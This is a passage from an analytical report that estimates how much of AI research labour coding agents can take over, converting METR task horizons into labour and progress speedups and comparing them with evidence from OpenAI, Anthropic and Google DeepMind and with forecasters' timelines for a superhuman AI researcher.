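| Hard cut-off at 50% success | 88% | 8.3 | 2.9 | 230 |
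| Weighted by chance of success | 69% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 20 |
| 30% of hours out of reach | 62% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Separate correction for each kind of work | 53% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 80% reliability threshold | 47% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Messiness discount of four | 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 | 2.2 |
| 80% threshold and discount of four | about 15% | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.5 |

For the last row, dividing the 80% horizon of 5.2 hours by four leaves tasks of up to 1.3 hours. Three quarters of METR's timed tasks are that short, but they account for only about 15% of the total hours, according to a rough calculation from the quartiles of task length.

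The messiness discount changes the speedup more than any other correction to the share. It reduces the speedup under Amdahl's law from 8.3 to 1.35, while the 80% threshold alone reduces it to 1.9. The tail index, k, matters about as much as the discount. With the hard cut-off and no other correction, Tadepalli's range for k gives speedups from 2.8 to 18.

These differences are so large because the speedup is inversely proportional to the share of work left to people. At a share of 88%, one more percentage point removes a twelfth of the remaining work and raises the speedup from 8.3 to 9.1, but at a share of 26%, it raises the speedup only from 1.35 to 1.37. An error in the horizon therefore changes the speedup far more when the share is high. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction gives shares from 64% to 96% and speedups from 2.8 to 25.

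Supervision time greatly reduces this sensitivity. If people spend a quarter of the original time on whatever they delegate, the same error in the horizon gives speedups between 1.9 and 3.6. A speedup of 10 or more therefore requires supervision to take less than a tenth of the time the work used to take, which is close to the best result among METR's seven staff.

The modelling choice that matters most also changes as agents improve. After three more doublings, at a horizon of 128 hours, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 21 with the messiness discount, compared with 3.3 if 30% of the hours stay out of agents' reach. With 25% supervision, these figures fall to 3.5 and 2.1. The discount hardly matters by then, because removing it would only raise the speedup from 3.5 to 3.9. The main limits are the time people spend supervising and any work that agents still can't do.

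### From labour to progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Greenblatt estimates the effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, using the formula

speedup of AI R&D = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If the laboratory has the same computing power as before, the last term is 1, and a labour speedup of 4 makes AI R&D about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast. Making overall progress twice as fast would take a labour speedup of about 5.3.

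| Labour speedup | Source in the running example | Speedup of AI R&D | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | Share of 88%, no supervision | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2.9 | Share of 88%, 25% supervision | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.35 | Share of 26%, no supervision | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. For a labour speedup of 8.3, that range gives a progress speedup between 1.6 and 3.3.

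None of these figures include the growth of computing power. Kwa writes that it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year. A laboratory would get that gain without help from AI, so it doesn't count toward the progress speedup.

#### Faster people or more people

Greenblatt's formula is for serial labour acceleration, in which everyone at the company works several times as fast. He considers parallel acceleration, in which the company has several times as many people, much less useful. Ten researchers can't finish ten experiments ten times as fast as one researcher if each experiment depends on the one before, and some of the researchers will end up trying the same idea.

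It isn't obvious which of these a delegable share provides. In his February model, Kwa treats freed labour as more people, since the whole staff can move to the tasks that agents can't do. He therefore gives labour a much smaller exponent, between about 0.1 and 0.35. A labour speedup of 8.3 then makes research 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast, instead of Greenblatt's 3.2. Greenblatt's figure applies to a researcher who finishes the same project sooner because agents do most of the steps, while Kwa's applies to a laboratory that uses the freed time to run more projects in parallel.

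#### Computing power for experiments

Both models assume that labour can partly replace computing power, for example when researchers plan experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between it and labour of 2.58, which means each could easily replace the other. When they looked at experiments on the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra labour adds nothing once experiments are using all the chips.

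*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these results inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A chip shortage would therefore affect most of what researchers use chips for, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it would cancel a large labour speedup or only reduce it.

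Cunningham and colleagues describe another reason a labour speedup can fail to carry over to research progress. AI will probably help most with algorithms whose results are easy to check, such as code that runs a finished model more efficiently, and less with the design of new kinds of model. Some of the easy gains are also limited. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress may then come in spurts that stall until AI can also help with the harder parts.

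### Tadepalli's conditions for an intelligence explosion

If faster progress produces better agents, and better agents speed up progress again, the acceleration could sustain itself. Tadepalli asks when this would happen with a fixed staff and fixed computing power, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. In his model two quantities must both exceed 1. The capability returns depend on how fast agents take over human work:

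capability returns = (k × s × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Here s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more computing power, and he puts it at 46%. The continuous yearly growth rates are 1.93 for the horizon (a doubling every 131 days) and 0.86 for staff. With k at 1.31 and σ at 0.61, he gets capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore cuts the human-only share of work by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the upper bound on research about elevenfold. A doubling would be enough to keep the process going.

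The efficiency returns depend on how quickly AI agents come to need less computing power for the same amount of work. They matter because agents that can do more tasks still have to share the same chips. Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so this condition is barely met.

He then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of the draws, the efficiency returns in 56%, and both did in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

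#### Why k and horizon growth matter so little here

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing k would remove only 2%, and knowing the growth of horizons would remove almost none. The small figure for k seems odd, since changing k alone moved the speedup from 2.8 to 18 in the running example.

The difference is that Tadepalli asks a yes-or-no question. The capability returns are usually well above 1, so a change in k or in horizon growth seldom changes the answer. With the other inputs at their main values, the lowest k in his range still gives capability returns of 1.4, and the slowest horizon growth gives 2.8. The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that a small change in them often decides the answer. The reliability threshold and a fixed messiness discount have no effect, because only the horizon's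 growth rate matters.

This result holds only for the range of k that Tadepalli chose. Below a k of about 0.38, the capability returns fall under 1 even with everything else at its main value. GDPval's task lengths correspond to a k of 0.34 by hours, which would give returns of 0.9. If agents can't do some research at any horizon, the human-only share eventually stops shrinking, and the capability condition fails for any k. Better data on very long tasks, and on work that agents can't do at all, could therefore matter much more than the 2% suggests.

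The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. Nor does the model include the possibility that AI becomes better than the best researchers at choosing what to work on, which could cause an explosion the model doesn't predict.

Cunningham and colleagues address the same question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of task lengths. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and see evidence that the gain per point is rising. But such reports can include Cadillac tasks, and if they do, the true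 gain in research value is less than 9% per point and further below the 15% threshold.

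## How the estimates compare with what laboratories report

At a 16-hour horizon, the hard cut-off gives a delegable share of 88%, which implies a labour speedup of 8.3 under Amdahl's law. METR's trend passed 16 hours around July 2026. If both figures are right, the leading laboratories should have been getting several times as much research out of each employee by the autumn. Data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now allow a rough check of this.

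### OpenAI's delegated tasks

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and from a sequel that OpenAI released under the same main title on November 18. They estimate how often coding agents finish the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The November figures, as summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), count a task only if the agent finished it without human intervention:

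| Human time of the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of this difference may be due to task length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

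Nobody timed people on these tasks. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to look for evidence of how each task had turned out, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably raises the success rates, since agents tend to do worse on work that is hard to check. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not match.

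#### The horizon these rates imply

With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, METR's success curve passes through both October figures if the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. The March figures give a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon on delegated work therefore doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. In October it was an eighteenth of the roughly 40 hours that the best models reach on METR's November tasks.

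At 80% success there was much less progress, because the October curve is flatter than the March one. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Both figures are very rough because the data start at two hours, but Naam's ratios imply similar 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. For the best models available on September 1, he extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. The gap he reports for OpenAI is smaller, at 33-fold, because it compares the same models for both horizons.

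The two October figures also help show whether messiness works as a discount or a ceiling. With a 40-hour horizon and the usual slope of 0.6, a discount of 16 predicts success rates of 47% for the shorter tasks and 33% for the longer ones, close to the reported 46% and 35%. A ceiling that puts about half of all tasks out of reach predicts 46% and 43%. The discount fits better, but two rounded percentages are weak evidence. Some of the discount may also arise because researchers don't use the best model for every task.

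Another part of the gap may arise because OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the project. If so, METR's outsiders would need longer for the same work. If they needed an extra hour and a half per task, 2.2 hours would become 3.7, leaving an 11-fold gap. If they took 18 times as long, the top of the range in METR's small comparison, there would be no gap. METR's few timings fit the fixed extra time better than the 18-fold increase.

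#### Researchers choose what to delegate

These success rates don't describe research as a whole, because researchers decide which tasks the agents get. A researcher might have ten three-hour tasks, four of which an agent can do. If she hands over those four and one more, the agent's success rate is 80%, although it can do only 40% of the work. Six months later, the agent can do six of the ten, and she trusts it enough to hand over all ten. Its success rate has fallen to 60%, even though the share of the work it can do has risen from 40% to 60%.

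OpenAI gives the same warning about its comparison of March with October. It found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before, which suggests that the rise in success rates understates how much the agents improved. The success rates themselves are more likely to be too high, because high-level planning, which is some of the work that agents find hardest, accounted for only a tiny part of what they produced.

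An unaided success rate also leaves out the labour that agents save when they need some help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that over 70% of these tasks succeeded with or without help. An intervention could be one sentence or an hour of debugging, so the higher figure can't simply replace the lower one.

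With the running example's duration distribution, a 2.5-hour horizon (40 hours divided by the discount of 16) gives a success-weighted share of about 34% and a labour speedup of 1.5. This estimate counts only work that agents do unaided, so the true figure is probably higher.

OpenAI's figures on agent use are a poor substitute for such a calculation. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, labour would have quadrupled, but the count includes failed attempts and work that nobody needed. The median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes notes that a shift to more expensive models could explain part of the increase.

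### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR measured the pace of progress rather than success on individual tasks. The assessment ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

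METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

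Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that part of the measured acceleration never happened, which matters for estimating the delegable share.

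A larger model can raise scores once without anybody doing research faster, and that jump could also look like an acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph several ways and finds that it fits a jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Even this reading leaves a substantial acceleration after the jump.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

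Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In its public report in August, it said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, however, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure, above twofold, plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its formal threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from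 before AI contributed much.

#### Anthropic's automation ratings

Anthropic's automation ratings, weighted by staff time, come closest to a direct measurement of the share of AI research work that can be delegated to AI agents. The company has published a graph of how the percentage of R&D tasks at each level of automation has changed.

To convert the percentages into a share of work that can be delegated, someone has to decide which level of autonomy counts. A task that an agent carries out under close direction takes much more of a person's time than one it handles alone, so the speedup depends on how much direction the agent needs. Anthropic also rates its own work, and without the individual ratings, outsiders can't check whether it rates, say, debugging and experimental design by the same standard.

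Forecasters have extended the graph anyway, including Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automating nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that agents will take over the remaining work as easily as the work they already do. If they learn judgment last, the line will flatten before they can do all of the research.

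### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so agents handled about 12% alone. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

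A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International covered on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have had newer models in mind, or a broader sense of the term than the one in the October report. The October report deserves more weight because it is backed by numbers.

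Even so, a steady index doesn't rule out a useful labour speedup. By Greenblatt's formula, staff who get 1.5 times as much done make overall progress only 1.17 times as fast, which would be hard to see in a noisy index. A labour speedup of 8.3 should make progress 2.5 times as fast, and Google DeepMind would have noticed that. Its October report is therefore good evidence against the 88% baseline with no supervision time, at least for that company.

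### What developers and staff say about their own speed

In METR's early-2025 developer study, the best-known experiment on AI and programming speed, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Agents have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about 2026. The developers' own estimates remain more relevant. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

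By the time of METR's larger follow-up, many developers didn't want to work without AI. They held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which are often the ones where AI helps most. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's work and does nothing for the rest, the true saving is 25%, but a developer who submits only the tasks where AI doesn't help will show no saving. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

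Surveys of laboratory staff avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but they depend on people judging their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in May, after Anthropic had cited it to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that it had itself struggled to get calibrated answers in the past. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence.

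Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely if it meant that everyone did everything four times as fast. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold with internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the company's eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

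In its November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, which is a better question than how many times faster they work. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the labour speedup is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The answer about computing power gives only 1.3 by Greenblatt's formula. Both answers are still hypothetical, but a researcher has probably thought harder about losing colleagues than about whether work is going four or twelve times as fast.

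### Working backwards to a share

Amdahl's law also runs in reverse. If L is the labour speedup,

delegable share = 1 − 1 / L

A labour speedup of 1.7 therefore implies a share of 41%, less than half of the baseline's 88%. The same number appears in discussions of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and it is tempting to put that into the formula too. But this 1.7 is a progress speedup, while Amdahl's law concerns hours of labour. Computing power contributes to progress as well, so labour has to speed up by more than 1.7 to produce it. Greenblatt's assumptions, with two thirds of progress from algorithms and a labour exponent of 0.55, give

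progress speedup = 1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55

For a progress speedup of 1.7, L is 3.7 and the share is 73%.

Cotra's estimate of the labour speedup is much higher. She starts from a doubling of overall progress, which on her assumptions requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Labour and experiments matter about equally in her simple model, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and each further one takes more work. She calls this estimate very uncertain.

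The next table compares the estimates. In the METR rows, 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling counts as an AI contribution of 2^0.8, or a factor of about 1.7.

| Evidence | Progress speedup due to AI | Labour speedup | Share under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, computing power given up | not measured | 1.3 | 25% |
| OpenAI staff, headcount given up | not measured | 1.7 | 40% |
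| METR on Anthropic, low end (1.3) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 42% |
| METR, models from all developers (1.4) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 50% |
| METR on Anthropic, main estimate (2) | 1.7 | 3.7 | 73% |
| METR on Anthropic, high end (3) | 2.4 | 7.9 | 87% |
| Cotra | 2 | 10 | 90% |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports | not measured | 12 | 92% |

The share depends heavily on the labour exponent, which nobody knows well. A progress speedup of 1.7 implies a share of 91% if the exponent is 0.3 and 64% if it is 0.7, the two ends of Greenblatt's plausible range. The exponent is lower if agents act more like extra staff than like faster staff. Even at Kwa's highest value, 0.35, the same progress speedup requires a labour speedup of 7.8.

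METR compared progress from October 2025 to October 2026 with progress in the period before. The best horizon grew from a few hours to about 40 hours during that year, so 16 hours is a fair figure for the later part of the year but too high for the start. Research also takes months to show up in a finished model. For both reasons, the labour speedup at the end of the year was probably higher than the average that the index reflects.

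#### What could close the gap

The gap between 88% and 73% is small enough that a single step in the estimate could explain it. If agents can take over 88% of the hours, but supervising them takes people 17% of the time that work used to take, the labour speedup is 3.7. In METR's transcripts of its own staff, the figure for supervision ranges from 8% to 67%, so 17% is easily possible. Weighting tasks by the chance of success explains the gap about as well. It gives a share of 69% and a labour speedup of 3.2, which by Greenblatt's formula makes progress 1.6 times as fast.

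Matching OpenAI's staff survey requires a bigger correction. Supervision would have to take 55% of the original time to bring the speedup at a share of 88% down to 1.7. That percentage is near the upper end of METR's range, so messiness probably matters too. OpenAI's task data also suggest this, since a discount of 16 fits both length bands and reduces the share to about a third, before counting any work that agents finish with help.

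Cotra's figure raises the opposite problem. Under Amdahl's law, a labour speedup of ten is impossible if supervision takes more than 10% of the original time, even when agents can take on every task. Only the best result among METR's seven staff was below 10%. If research at Anthropic is going ten times as fast, people there must spend very little time on what they delegate, or the work agents do must partly make up for work only people can do. It is at least as likely that labour matters more to progress than Cotra's square rule assumes. With an exponent on labour of 0.7 instead of 0.5, algorithms that improve 2.5 times as fast require a labour speedup of 3.7 rather than 6.3.

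The horizon route therefore fits Anthropic's evidence better than the 41% figure suggests, and fits OpenAI's and Google's worse. Some of this may reflect real differences between the companies, as Anthropic may have had stronger models in internal use or reorganised its research around them earlier. The kind of evidence also differs, since the Anthropic estimate rests on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks, while OpenAI's rates come from whatever tasks researchers had that day.

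### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

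Lifland and colleagues used several methods, none of which converts a horizon into a share:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation ratings continue on trend | late 2027 |
| Labour gains reported by staff continue to grow exponentially | mid-2028 |

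The earliest date comes from the full model, in which automation feeds back into progress. That date moves later if the speedup in May 2026 was only 1.2, because the model's runs then grow more slowly. The latest date is based on self-reports, which the forecasters acknowledge may be too optimistic. The agreement among the dates gives them only limited support, because most of the methods use data from the same company. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate than its 1.9 for Anthropic, the first two dates are much less well supported.

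Not everyone who follows the subject had expected so little acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, and notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, which by his own formula corresponds to a labour speedup of no more than two.

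Naam rejects the new forecasts. He argues that forecasters built their models when they had no data from real research, and should now give more weight to what OpenAI and Google have published. On those figures, agents that can reliably do a 12-minute task are a long way from replacing a research staff. His critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the 80% horizon however good the agents were. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's success rates by task length would show whether its agents do much better on everyday research, or whether its benchmark scores also overstate how well its agents do that work.
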